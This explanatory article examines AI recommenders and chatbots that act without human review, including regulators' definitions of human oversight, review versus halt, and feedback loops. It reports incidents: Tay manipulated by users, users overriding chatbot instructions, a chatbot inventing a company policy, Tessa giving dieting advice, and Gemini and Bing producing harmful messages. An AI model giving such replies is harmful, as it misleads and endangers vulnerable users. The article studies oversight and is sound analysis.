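# AI systems that run with no human able to stop them: recommenders, chatbots and their risks

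## What it means to have no human in the loop

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much a person has to do before their outputs take effect. Some only advise, for example by suggesting a diagnosis for a doctor to evaluate. Others act on people directly, and nobody looks at an output before it reaches the person it affects. Engineers and regulators describe such systems as having no human in the loop, or as "human-out-of-the-loop". The usual examples are recommenders, which choose and order the items a person sees, mostly using records of past behaviour, and chatbots, which talk with people in ordinary language.

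When a customer opens an online shop's home page, a recommender picks a dozen products out of a very large catalogue in the moment before the page loads. If one of them is a slimming product and the customer is recovering from an eating disorder, nobody can stop that recommendation, because no employee sees it before the customer does. But several people could probably switch off the recommender itself: the engineers who run it, their managers, and perhaps a software company that rents it to the shop.

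A review is a person's check of a single decision before it takes effect. A halt ends or suspends a whole system, or one of its functions. The shop has a halt but no review, and much of the confusion about systems without a human in the loop comes from treating the two as the same.

### Definitions from Singapore, ASEAN and the OECD

Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), publishes the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020) as voluntary guidance for companies that use AI. Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* still lists it as current for AI that makes predictions from past data. The framework distinguishes three arrangements.

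With a human in the loop, the AI supplies recommendations or other input, and no decision goes ahead until a person acts. PDPC's example is the doctor with the diagnosis tool. With a human over the loop (many writers say "on the loop"), a person supervises and can take over when the model fails or something unexpected happens. PDPC's example is satellite navigation, where the driver can change the route partway through because of congestion. This example is rather weak, because a driver who has to turn the wheel at every junction is close to being in the loop. With the human out of the loop, nobody oversees the execution of decisions. PDPC's examples are a recommender that suggests products based on demographic and behavioural profiles, and an airline's scheduling software.

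ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, uses the same categories in its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. Its clearer example of a human over the loop is a car in "full self-driving" mode whose driver must keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. For human-out-of-the-loop, ASEAN writes that the system has full control "without the option of human override", a phrase PDPC also uses. Read literally, this means nobody could intervene even if they wanted to. But the sentence before it states only that the system does not need human intervention, and the example that follows is recommendation algorithms that push products to users with no person screening or approving them. A system can meet both descriptions and still have an off switch. PDPC's one-page summary, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, omits the override condition and describes the arrangement as AI making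 the final decision without human involvement.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* in 2022. It has four levels of "action autonomy":

- No-action autonomy, or human support: the system cannot act on its output, which a person uses or disregards at will.
- Low-action autonomy, or human-in-the-loop: the system acts on its output if a person agrees.
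- Medium-action autonomy, or human-on-the-loop: the system acts unless a person vetoes.
- High-action autonomy, or human-out-of-the-loop: the system acts without human involvement.

The OECD's scale draws its lines in slightly different places from Singapore's. The doctor in the PDPC's example is in the loop, but the OECD puts a tool that only suggests a diagnosis one level below that, with no autonomy to act. The OECD's top level also doesn't specify whether a person can override the system; "without human involvement" describes only what happens when it runs.

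People find these labels hard to apply. In June 2021 the OECD invited people from government, business, universities and civil society to classify real systems, and 51 of them classified an online shop's recommendation engine. Their answers showed "low" consistency on both its autonomy and the degree of human involvement, which in the OECD's scoring means roughly that no answer drew more than half of the responses. The 28 who classified AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, agreed closely on both. The OECD's explanation is that agreement falls as the description of a system becomes more general. This is plausible but can hardly be the full explanation, because agreement on autonomy was also low for credit scoring, which is a specific application. The OECD's published framework rates credit scoring as low autonomy, while OECD (2022) slides presenting the same framework rate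 it as medium, with a human on the loop. Either rating could be right for a particular bank, depending on whether a clerk must agree to each decision or can only object to it.

### Gates and switches

The vocabulary is older than the systems it now describes. The OECD traces its levels to work in aviation by the engineer Mica Endsley in 1987. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out an influential scale of automation in 2000. At level 5 of their scale, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. People debating autonomous weapons have also long used the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", because the difference bears on whether a use of force is lawful. A cockpit or a single weapon involves one machine and a few grave decisions, so checking a decision can be nearly the same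 as stopping the machine. The terms may fit a shop recommender badly because it makes an enormous number of small decisions, each for a person in circumstances that won't recur.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) try to improve the vocabulary by defining the terms according to what a person causes rather than where the person stands. They argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, which is lost when it is treated as one more increment on a scale. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision or the process itself.

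A human is in the loop if decisions stop when that person is removed. A manager who must sign every hiring recommendation is a gate, even if she signs without reading, because nothing takes effect without her signature. If recommendations take effect unless she objects within a day, she is a switch, however carefully she reads them. Those she lets pass would also have taken effect in her absence, but her attention still has value because she would have stopped a bad one.

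An approval step therefore may not be much of a safeguard. For Baum and Laux, a person who has to click "approve" before anything can happen is a component of the process, and clicking alone does not make that person an overseer. They keep the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared and placed to monitor the system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes the approval step an even weaker safeguard.

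People can exercise control over an AI system at different times. In what Baum and Laux call the synchronous mode, a person can intervene before a decision takes effect, typically by watching a dashboard. The wait can be any length, so a firm that holds back a day's decisions until somebody has checked them still has synchronous control. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews logs every day or audits the system every week, then adjusts its settings or has it retrained, but decisions already made stand. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits beforehand on what the system may do. This counts as control, rather than ordinary design, only if the person can observe how the system behaves in use and revise the limits.

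A system can have one of these kinds of control without another. A self-driving car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, so there is no synchronous control. But if a person can adjust the sensitivity or the distance at which braking starts, there is anticipatory control. In the shop, a list of products that the recommender may never show is also anticipatory control, and a weekly look at complaints is asynchronous control. The list keeps the slimming product from the customer only if somebody thought to include it. The weekly check comes too late for that customer but might spare the next one.

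A person's role can also differ between processes in the same system. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms but reroutes around traffic by default, so the driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing. PDPC reports a similar arrangement at Suade Labs, whose software helps banks produce the reports that regulators require. People are in the loop for the software's output, where a mistake would be expensive, and over the loop for tuning the model.

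PDPC classes the shop's food recommender as human-out-of-the-loop, even though no sale goes through without the customer. It treats her freedom to decline as a reason to rate the harm of a bad recommendation as low. This classification seems right, because the customer can refuse the purchase only after she has seen the recommendation, and by then it has already had whatever effect it has. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Somebody has to type a question before a reply appears, but the question is an input to the process, and no human intervenes between it and the reply.

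Singapore's guidance for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as browsers or payment services, also treats different actions differently. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". MDDI (2026), the responsible ministry, told parliament that organisations should still not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. An agent run this way would need human review before some actions but not others.

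### Review and halt as separate questions

PDPC and ASEAN both use product recommenders as their example of a system with the human out of the loop. If the definition requires that no override exist, product recommenders don't meet it, because a shop's engineers can normally turn the recommender off and show every customer the same list of bestsellers.

PDPC assumes this kind of control in its own cases. Its imaginary food retailer regularly reconsiders whether to keep the human out of the loop, which implies that it has a choice. Its real case is Grab, a ride-hailing company that has to match passengers with drivers more than 5,000 times a minute. No person could check each match, and a poor match seldom endangers anyone's life, so Grab chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach while continuously reviewing the model's performance. Baum and Laux would classify someone at Grab who studies the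 model's performance and can change the model as on the loop, in the asynchronous mode.

On a more charitable reading, "override" may refer to a single decision, so that nobody at Grab can step in when a passenger is matched with a driver. The examples are then fine, but the phrase doesn't indicate whether anybody can stop the system. "Human-out-of-the-loop" therefore has a loose sense, in which no person reviews the decisions, and a strict sense, in which no person can override or halt the system either. Treating review and halt as separate questions gives four cases.

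| | Someone can halt the system | Nobody can halt the system |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each decision | A diagnosis tool: the doctor decides every case, and the hospital can withdraw the tool | A homing missile that launches only on a person's order and that nobody can recall in flight |
| No person reviews each decision | A shop's recommender: nobody sees a suggestion before the customer does, and engineers can switch the system off | Emergency braking in a self-driving car, for the seconds that the manoeuvre lasts |

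The strict sense covers only the bottom right-hand cell. Even the example there applies only during a journey, since the manufacturer can alter the braking system between journeys. Claims that nobody can stop a system usually need to specify who is trying and how long they have. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises companies to make sure that a person can take control, or can shut the system down safely where human control is not possible.

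The bottom left-hand cell includes both the shop's recommender and the self-driving car with an attentive driver, which ASEAN classes as human-over-the-loop. Both systems act by default, and somebody could stop them. They differ in whether anyone is watching and how soon that person could act.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that review and intervention are inseparable, because a person who sees something going wrong has to be able to react. This is sound advice for designers, since review is of little use to someone who can't act on the findings, and an off switch does little good if nobody ever has a reason to use it. But it does not accurately describe existing systems, because a shop can have an off switch without any review.

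Some of the disagreement is also about words. Herrmann means people who monitor a process as it runs and temporarily change its course. For example, a driver who sees a group of small children coming pauses the automatic parking until they have passed, then lets the car continue. Herrmann distinguishes this from an emergency stop, which ends the process altogether. Both are halts as the term is used here, since it includes suspension, but they differ greatly in how much they disrupt, and an organisation may be willing to pause a system that it would never shut down.

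### Who holds the switch

Even when a system can be halted, the power to halt it may belong to someone else. Baum and Laux use two roles from the European Union's AI Act. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The provider is responsible from the system's first deployment until its retirement. During that period, the deployer follows its own routine of setting the system up, running it and inspecting the results.

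A shop that rents its recommender is a deployer. It can remove the recommender from its own pages, but it may be unable to retrain the model. The company that built the model is the provider, and can change or withdraw it for every shop that uses it. A shop that builds its own recommender is both deployer and provider, so it can do all of these things.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of AI incidents with companies' financial filings, follows the AI Act in not counting a private user as a deployer. It uses the term "AI subjects" for people affected by a system. In one of its cases, from November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was the provider, and the student was the subject. A student in that position can close the window, but this ends only one conversation, and the chatbot keeps running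 for everyone else.

The OECD therefore lists whether users can opt out of a system, or challenge its output, separately from how autonomously the system acts. The shop's customer may be able to turn off personalised suggestions and never see the slimming product again, but the recommender will go on showing it to other people with the same history.

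## How a product recommender acts without review

When the customer recovering from an eating disorder opens the shop's home page, a series of automatic steps shows her the slimming product in less than a second. People designed those steps and decide from time to time whether to change them.

### One page view, step by step

The process begins before the customer arrives, with the shop's log of what she has searched for, which products she has opened and what she has bought. If she looked at several diet products during a bad week, the log contains those visits but not the reason for them, so in the data she resembles any customer who wants to lose weight.

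Next, the system has to narrow down the catalogue. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) explains that large online shops have millions of products, too many for computers to score for every request in the time available. A faster, cruder search, which engineers call retrieval, first picks out a manageable set of candidates. Several searches can run side by side, so that some candidates match what the customer seems to want and others are new, in season or popular in her region.

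A more elaborate model then scores each candidate. A simple formula would be:

score = chance of a click × chance of a purchase after a click × price

A product's score is the revenue the shop can expect from showing it once. With invented numbers, the model might predict an 8% chance that the customer clicks on the slimming product and a 10% chance that she buys it if she clicks. At a price of $25, its score is 20 cents. A pair of running shoes at $80, with chances of 3% and 4%, scores 9.6 cents, and a $12 novel, with chances of 5% and 10%, scores 6 cents. The slimming product comes first because of her history, and since the formula has no term for harm, the vulnerability that makes the suggestion harmful only raises its rank.

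*OneRank* (2026) gives the formula used in a system at Shopee, an online marketplace based in Singapore. The formula has the same three factors, plus terms for advertising revenue and relevance to what the customer is looking for. The company tunes the weight of each part, and the system can score up to 4,096 candidates for a single request.

The last stage before display adjusts the list as a whole. *E2E-GRec* (2025) names diversity, fairness and monetisation among the aims companies pursue here. A shop may also apply simple rules at this stage, such as dropping products that are out of stock or that it has decided never to recommend.

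The customer now sees a dozen products, including the slimming product. The shop logs whether she clicks, buys or scrolls past, and uses her response to train the next version of the model. On the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, the retrieval model in *RankGR* (2026) trains on a stream of incoming data, so the next version can follow quickly.

A human reviewer could hardly keep up with this sequence. *UniRec* (2026) reports that a conventional pipeline takes 266 milliseconds, and Shopee has tested a single model that does the whole job in 110 milliseconds. According to *TBGRecall* (2025), the "Guess You Like" section of Taobao's home page generates hundreds of millions of exposures a day. At one second each, reviewing 100 million exposures would take about 3,500 people a full eight-hour day.

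### Where people act

Someone at the shop chose expected revenue as the objective for scoring products, when they could have chosen the chance that a customer keeps the product and is glad of it. Such choices affect every list, but not always as one would hope. If the shop dropped price from the formula and ranked products by the chance of a sale, the novel would move above the shoes, but the slimming product would still come first.

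People also write the filters and decide how to test changes. In an A/B test, the shop shows one random group of customers a new version of the recommender and another group the old version, then compares the results. Shopee tested its single model this way, with 20% of traffic in each group. Clicks per page view rose by 5.37%, orders by 4.76% and the value of goods sold by 5.60%. Those results are a good commercial reason to adopt the new version. *UniRec* also takes the gain in clicks as a sign that users were more satisfied, which is less certain because people click for many reasons.

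AI agents can now do part of this work. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes a system in which agents propose settings for the ranking stages, including the balance between short-term engagement and longer-term goals, and live tests then evaluate the proposals. Someone still has to choose the metrics for judging the proposals, but an engineer no longer has to pick the weights.

None of these tasks requires anyone to look at a particular customer's list. Engineers decide what kinds of product the system will favour for millions of people, and they mostly see the results as averages.

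### A feedback loop in numbers

Because customers' responses become training data, a recommender learns partly from the effects of its own earlier choices. As a result, a product that gets ahead by luck can stay ahead. Suppose two products are equally attractive, and 5% of the people who see either one buy it. The shop shows each product 100 times, and by chance the first sells 6 and the second sells 4. The system ranks products by number of sales and from then on gives the leader 900 of every 1,000 views.

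| | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Early views | 100 | 100 |
| Early sales | 6 | 4 |
| Views in the next round | 900 | 100 |
| Sales in the next round, at 5% | 45 | 5 |
| Total sales | 51 | 9 |
| Total sales per 100 views | 5.1 | 4.5 |

After one round, the first product has 51 sales and the second has 9. Both sold at the same rate in the new round, so it gives no reason to prefer either product. An analyst who looks only at sales would still conclude that customers prefer the first product by more than five to one and that the system ranked them correctly.

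The shop can remove the error by correcting for exposure. It divides each product's sales in the round by that product's share of the views, which gives 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50 for the first and 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 for the second. Each product would have made 50 sales with all 1,000 views.

The shop can instead divide all sales so far by all views so far, as in the last row of the table. The rates are then 5.1% and 4.5%. The remaining gap comes from chance in the first 200 views and shrinks as data accumulate. After ten rounds, the rates are 5.01% and 4.91%. The gap between 5.1% and 4.5% still wouldn't justify giving the first product nine-tenths of the views, because a rate from only 200 views can easily be off by 1.5 percentage points.

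The loop does more damage when the unlucky product is the better one. If 6% of viewers would buy the second product and 5% the first, the same early sales of 6 and 4 would put the second product behind. It would then sell about 6 per round against the leader's 45, and would never catch up. The shop would make 51 sales per 1,000 views, but could make 59 by swapping the two. It can't see the missing 8 in its sales reports because it has never tried the other order.

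Real corrections are harder, partly because people click less on items further down a list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, assume that an item's pull falls with its rank *n* as *n*^(−0.8), roughly in line with observed clicks. On that assumption, the tenth item has about 16% of the pull of the first. To correct for this, a shop has to record what each customer saw and in what position, as well as what they clicked. A product that nobody has seen has no sales record to correct, so the system must sometimes show products whose appeal is still uncertain, which engineers call exploration.

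### Evidence from simulations and live tests

Chaney and colleagues simulated such loops with communities of 100 users and ten new items at every step. Each user had fixed tastes, so the researchers knew how much any item would benefit them. They compared several common types of recommender, which lacked this information, with an ideal one that ranked items by their true benefit to each user. To measure how alike users' behaviour became, they took pairs of similar users and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one of them had consumed.

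When the researchers trained a recommender only once, this overlap rose slightly above its level under the ideal recommender and then fell back. When they retrained it at every step, on behaviour it had already influenced, the overlap kept growing without a matching gain in benefit. This happened with every type of recommender except one that recommended at random. Users whose behaviour had converged more also tended to benefit less. In a preliminary trial, weighting the data (a technique related to the correction for exposure above) increased benefit and reduced the overlap.

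Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a different loop, in which people's tastes also change. In their model, each time the system shows an item, the user's interest in it shifts a little, in a direction that depends on whether the user clicks. They proved that under fairly mild conditions, if the system never stops showing an item, the user's interest in it drifts without limit from where it began, and the recommender can only affect how fast this happens.

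They then ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps, each showing five items at a time. The recommender that always picked the items whose appeal grew most quickly narrowed a user's interests fastest. One with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests came second, and one that chose at random was the slowest. In this model, therefore, the accuracy that engineers usually aim for speeds up the narrowing.

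Exploration may also have opposite effects in the two kinds of loop. It gives the second of the two products above a fair trial, but in Jiang and colleagues' model it can speed up the drift, because a system that tries more items is more likely to find the ones a person will become fixated on. As a remedy, they suggest a steady supply of new items, so that the system can limit how often each person sees any one of them.

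These results depend on what the researchers assumed. Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed, while Jiang and colleagues assumed that interest tends to reinforce itself. Jiang and colleagues describe the field data on whether real people behave in either way as conflicting. They cite a 2014 analysis of the film website MovieLens, in which both the films recommended to users and the films they engaged with became less varied over time. But they also cite a 2015 study of Facebook, which found that users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. Several studies of online news that they cite found evidence against echo chambers.

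In live tests on Taobao, *RankGR* ran on 5% of traffic from 20 to 27 January, supplied about half of the items that people saw, and raised the number of transactions by 0.57%. *TBGRecall* also ran for a week on 5% of traffic and raised transactions by 0.60%. These small effects suggest that improving one part of a mature recommender changes what people buy only slightly. The tests provide little evidence about feedback loops, because the comparison group also used a recommender that learns from past behaviour, and a week is too short to observe a loop that takes months to build.

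*AgenticRecTune* comes somewhat closer, because its live test measured diversity as well as engagement, and both rose when the agents tuned an early ranking stage. This is some evidence that a company can avoid narrowing if it measures diversity and tunes for it. To find out how strong the loop is, a company would probably have to keep a random group of customers on a non-personalised list for months and accept the lost sales.

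### Three failures and how long they lasted

On Monday 18 September 2017, the British broadcaster Channel 4 News reported that Amazon was automatically suggesting combinations of goods that could help someone make a bomb. Three days earlier, an apparently home-made bomb had injured 30 people on a London Underground train. According to Reuters' *Amazon Reviewing Its Site After Being Found to Suggest Bomb-Making Ingredients* (2017), the suggestions appeared under "Frequently bought together" and "Customers who bought this item also bought". Amazon announced on the Wednesday that it was reviewing its website. The failure lasted longer than the two days between the broadcast and the announcement, but Reuters does not give the dates when the pairings first appeared or when Amazon removed them.

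The names of the two features suggest that they count which goods customers buy together. If so, nobody at Amazon had to deliberately link these goods, and the count would be the same whatever the buyers wanted them for. Amazon said that it sells only products that comply with UK law (Los Angeles Times, 2017). That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because the danger came from the combination. A filter that checks each product separately would have passed all of them.

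A second Amazon case is more troubling because the company had reportedly received warnings. *Incident 156* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, describes complaints to Amazon about products that people had used in suicide attempts. Amazon's system reportedly kept selling the products and suggesting others to go with them.

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts much as a shop ranks products, and a step that the company calls downranking lowers those that fact-checkers or automated checks have marked as doubtful. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) draws on an internal report to describe how this step failed. The fault entered the software in 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when engineers saw a sudden surge of misinformation. Accounts that had repeatedly spread it were getting up to 30% more views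 instead of being suppressed. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

The time from October to 11 March is between 19 and 23 weeks, or about five months, though The Verge describes it as six. The fault had been in the software for more than two years. The internal report found that as many as half of all News Feed views during those five months were open to potential "integrity risks", which doesn't mean that half contained something harmful.

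Facebook's parent company, Meta, confirmed the fault but disputed its importance. It told The Verge that it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. TechHQ quotes a Meta spokesman as saying that the article had "vastly overstated" the fault, because there was no lasting effect on problematic content. Both accounts could be right, since a surge can reach many people without noticeably changing a long-term average.

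The fault on Instagram, which Meta also owns, was much shorter and easier to notice. In late February 2025, the app's short-video feed, Reels, began showing some people one violent clip after another, including videos of killings. Reuters' *Meta fixes error that flooded Instagram Reels with violent videos* (2025) reported that the problem was worldwide and that the number of people affected was unclear. Meta apologised for an "error" but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*.

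News reports differ on the dates. Duffy, in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, written for CNN, reports that users complained on Tuesday 25 February, while a later CBS News investigation describes feeds suddenly filling with violent videos on the 26th. According to The Express Tribune's *Meta Apologizes for Surge of Graphic Content on Instagram Reels* (2025), Meta said on Wednesday the 26th that it had fixed the error, but Reuters dates the announcement to Thursday.

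The fault therefore probably lasted one or two days, or a little longer if it began before people complained. Its end date is also uncertain. CNBC's *Meta says it fixed 'error' after Instagram users report a flood* reports that CNBC staff could still view graphic posts on Wednesday night in the United States. But this doesn't prove the fault was still active, because users told CBS News they had seen unwanted violence on Instagram both before and after the incident.

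Many of the clips carried a "sensitive content" warning, so Instagram's automated checks had apparently identified them correctly, but the recommender promoted them anyway. Some users told CNBC that they saw such videos even with the content filter at its strictest setting. The filter affects only videos that the checks have flagged, and the checks miss some. CBS News found an account that posted two clips of serious road accidents on the same day, and only one received a warning.

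### Why the faults are hard to see

Everyone who opens a personalised feed sees a different list, so harmful recommendations to one person may be invisible to others. In 404 Media's *Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence*, a reader with an account about cycling told a journalist that his Reels feed, usually dogs and bikes, had turned into videos of people dying. The journalist had to log in to the reader's account to check. The shop's engineers have a similar problem. When they open the home page, they see suggestions based on their own purchases, and a test account with no history would show different ones, so neither would show them what the customer with the slimming product sees.

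Reviewing every recommendation individually can still miss some harms. IMDA's *Annex C* illustrates this with Singapore's imaginary food retailer, whose recommender PDPC regards as low-risk. The recommender might consistently promote sugary drinks to customers with a particular profile. A reviewer would have no reason to object to any one of those suggestions. The pattern shows only when somebody adds up the suggestions for that group over time, and IMDA notes that a shop may see it as a problem only after concern about diabetes has grown.

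The numbers that companies watch can also improve while harm grows. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Matthew Furman, who runs dozens of Instagram pages of violent clips, told CBS News that he gained about 200,000 followers on the day of the Reels fault. He said such videos always get the most engagement, so a change in the algorithm pushed them hardest. He has no inside knowledge of the cause, but his account fits how a system that ranks by predicted engagement would behave if a safeguard failed.

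Warning screens can make the data still more misleading. In studies by the psychologist Victoria Bridgeland and her colleagues, people chose to uncover hidden posts at rates as high as 90%, which she attributes partly to curiosity about what a vague warning conceals. A recommender that counts those taps as interest would show people more such posts. In the shop, every sale of the slimming product to someone with an eating disorder likewise counts as a success for the model that suggested it and, in an A/B test, as evidence for the version that sells more.

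Each of the three failures came to light because of some favourable circumstance. At Facebook, fact-checkers had already marked the accounts that spread misinformation, so engineers could measure the rise in views, though they took months to find the cause. Channel 4 News found the Amazon pairings by browsing the site as a customer would. The Reels fault was so shocking, and affected so many people at once, that users were discussing it publicly within a day or so. None of these circumstances applies to the slimming product. No fact-checker has marked it, a journalist with a different browsing history would not see it, and the customer may assume that everyone else is getting the same suggestion.

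## How a chatbot acts without review

Suppose the customer has bought the slimming product and asks in the shop's chat window, "Is this safe for me, and can I send it back once it's open?" She is asking first for advice and then for a promise on the shop's behalf. The chatbot replies a few seconds later, without any employee reading the answer.

### One message, step by step

The language model behind the chatbot receives much more text than the customer types. The shop's software starts with the operator's instructions, called the system prompt. These might give the chatbot a name, set a friendly tone and restrict it to the shop's business. The software may also look up documents such as the returns policy and add extracts from them. It then adds the earlier messages in the conversation, followed by the new question.

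The model retains nothing from one message to the next, so the software resends the conversation with each new message. Some services add notes saved from previous conversations. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets very long, the software has to drop or summarise the oldest part. If the customer mentioned her eating disorder at the start, that detail may be lost.

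Before the model answers, an automatic classifier may check the message. This is usually a smaller model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a category such as self-harm or violence. If the estimate exceeds the threshold the company has set for that category, the software can block the message, pass it to a more cautious model, show a helpline number or alert a person. The customer's question would probably stay below the thresholds, because people often ask whether a product is safe.

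The model then produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. For example, if the answer about returns has an 80% chance of beginning with "yes" and a 20% chance of beginning with "no", about one customer in five will get a "no", even though the policy is the same for everyone.

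A second classifier may check the reply. Many chatbots display words as the model produces them, so this check must either work on unfinished sentences or run after the customer has started reading. A company can instead hold the reply until the check is complete, but this makes the chatbot slower. Even then, a classifier built to catch self-harm or violence would let through a false sentence about refunds, because it resembles neither and looks much like a true one.

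Finally, the software delivers the reply or hands the conversation to a person. A shop's software might hand it over when a customer asks for an employee or when a classifier flags a problem. Employees set these rules in advance, along with the instructions, documents and thresholds, and decide whether anyone will be on duty to take over.

### How this differs from recommending products

A shop can check everything its recommender might show and remove the bad items beforehand, because they are all in its catalogue. It can't do this for a chatbot's replies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^50, or 10^250, possible sequences of 50 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many for anyone to check. The shop can still test samples and filter out some kinds of reply.

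The user's words reach the model in the same stream of text as the shop's instructions, and a determined user can sometimes persuade the model to ignore those instructions. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 reported incidents from two public databases. They argue that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request that competes with other requests, and that the system can still break it.

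A user can also fail to steer a chatbot toward a safer conversation. In February 2023, a journalist spent two hours trying to bring Microsoft's Bing chatbot back to ordinary searches while it produced declarations of love and messages urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft later limited the length of sessions, but that limit was not in place during his conversation.

That remedy makes sense because errors can build up. If each reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* replies is 1 − 0.999^*n*, or 18% for 200 replies. Replies in a conversation are not independent, however, because the model produces each one from text that includes its earlier replies. After a bad reply, the conversation may well continue to go wrong.

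OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in December 2025 that its Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to about 99% of single test messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. The longer conversations were also deliberately difficult, so length may not explain the whole gap.

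People may also act on a chatbot's replies because they take them as advice or as statements from a company. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The parents in that lawsuit allege that their 31-year-old daughter came off her epilepsy medicine by following a schedule from ChatGPT that no doctor had approved. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when the article appeared.

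In a less serious case, the software company Cursor's support chatbot, which signed its replies "Sam", explained a login fault by citing a company policy that did not exist. According to Wang and colleagues, customers took this as an official statement, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. New York City's official chatbot for businesses also gave wrong information about the law.

### Tay

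Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the style of a young American and was meant to entertain people of about that age. Within hours it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler. The posts were public, so users and journalists saw them at once.

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after about 16 hours and deleted the worst messages. By then Tay had posted roughly 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute. Two days after the launch, Microsoft vice-president Peter Lee apologised in a blog post. He blamed a coordinated attack by some users and admitted that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" in failing to prepare for it.

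Wang and colleagues classify Tay as a case of drift, in which the chatbot adapted to a build-up of harmful messages from users. This can explain only part of what happened, because some of the most notorious tweets were text that users had asked Tay to repeat. Removing the repeat function would have prevented those tweets, but would not have stopped the chatbot from learning from abusive conversations.

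Tay also shows that a chatbot taken offline may not stay offline. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally made Tay public again during testing, and it flooded its followers with messages until the company took it offline again.

### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a telephone and online helpline where staff and volunteers talked with people who had eating disorders. In 2023, shortly after the helpline staff voted to form a union, NEDA announced that the helpline would close at the start of June. NEDA was also offering Tessa, a chatbot that its developers had designed to help prevent eating disorders, not to replace the helpline.

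Researchers had tested Tessa in a randomised trial with 700 women and found it reduced their worries about weight and body shape. That version followed a script, so people could read every possible reply before the chatbot went live. Cass, which operated the software for NEDA, later added a feature that generated replies. NEDA's chief executive said the charity had not known about the change, while Cass's chief executive said the contract covered it.

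At the end of May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried NEDA's chatbot, Tessa. She reported that it advised her to lose weight by counting calories and eating less. This is ordinary dieting advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A NEDA official at first publicly dismissed her account, but after seeing her screenshots, NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, within about a day of her first posts. Tessa had been available since 2022, but it is unclear how long it had been giving such advice.

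NEDA was the deployer and Cass the provider. NEDA could switch Tessa off, and did so quickly once it believed Maxwell. But it was relying on a trial of a version no longer in use, and it evidently had no check of its own that would have caught the change. The helpline also closed as planned, so people could not turn to NEDA's volunteers instead of Tessa.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. On the same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduced rate. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

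The chatbot's reply contained a link to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read it. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected this argument because it found no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. Air Canada also claimed, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

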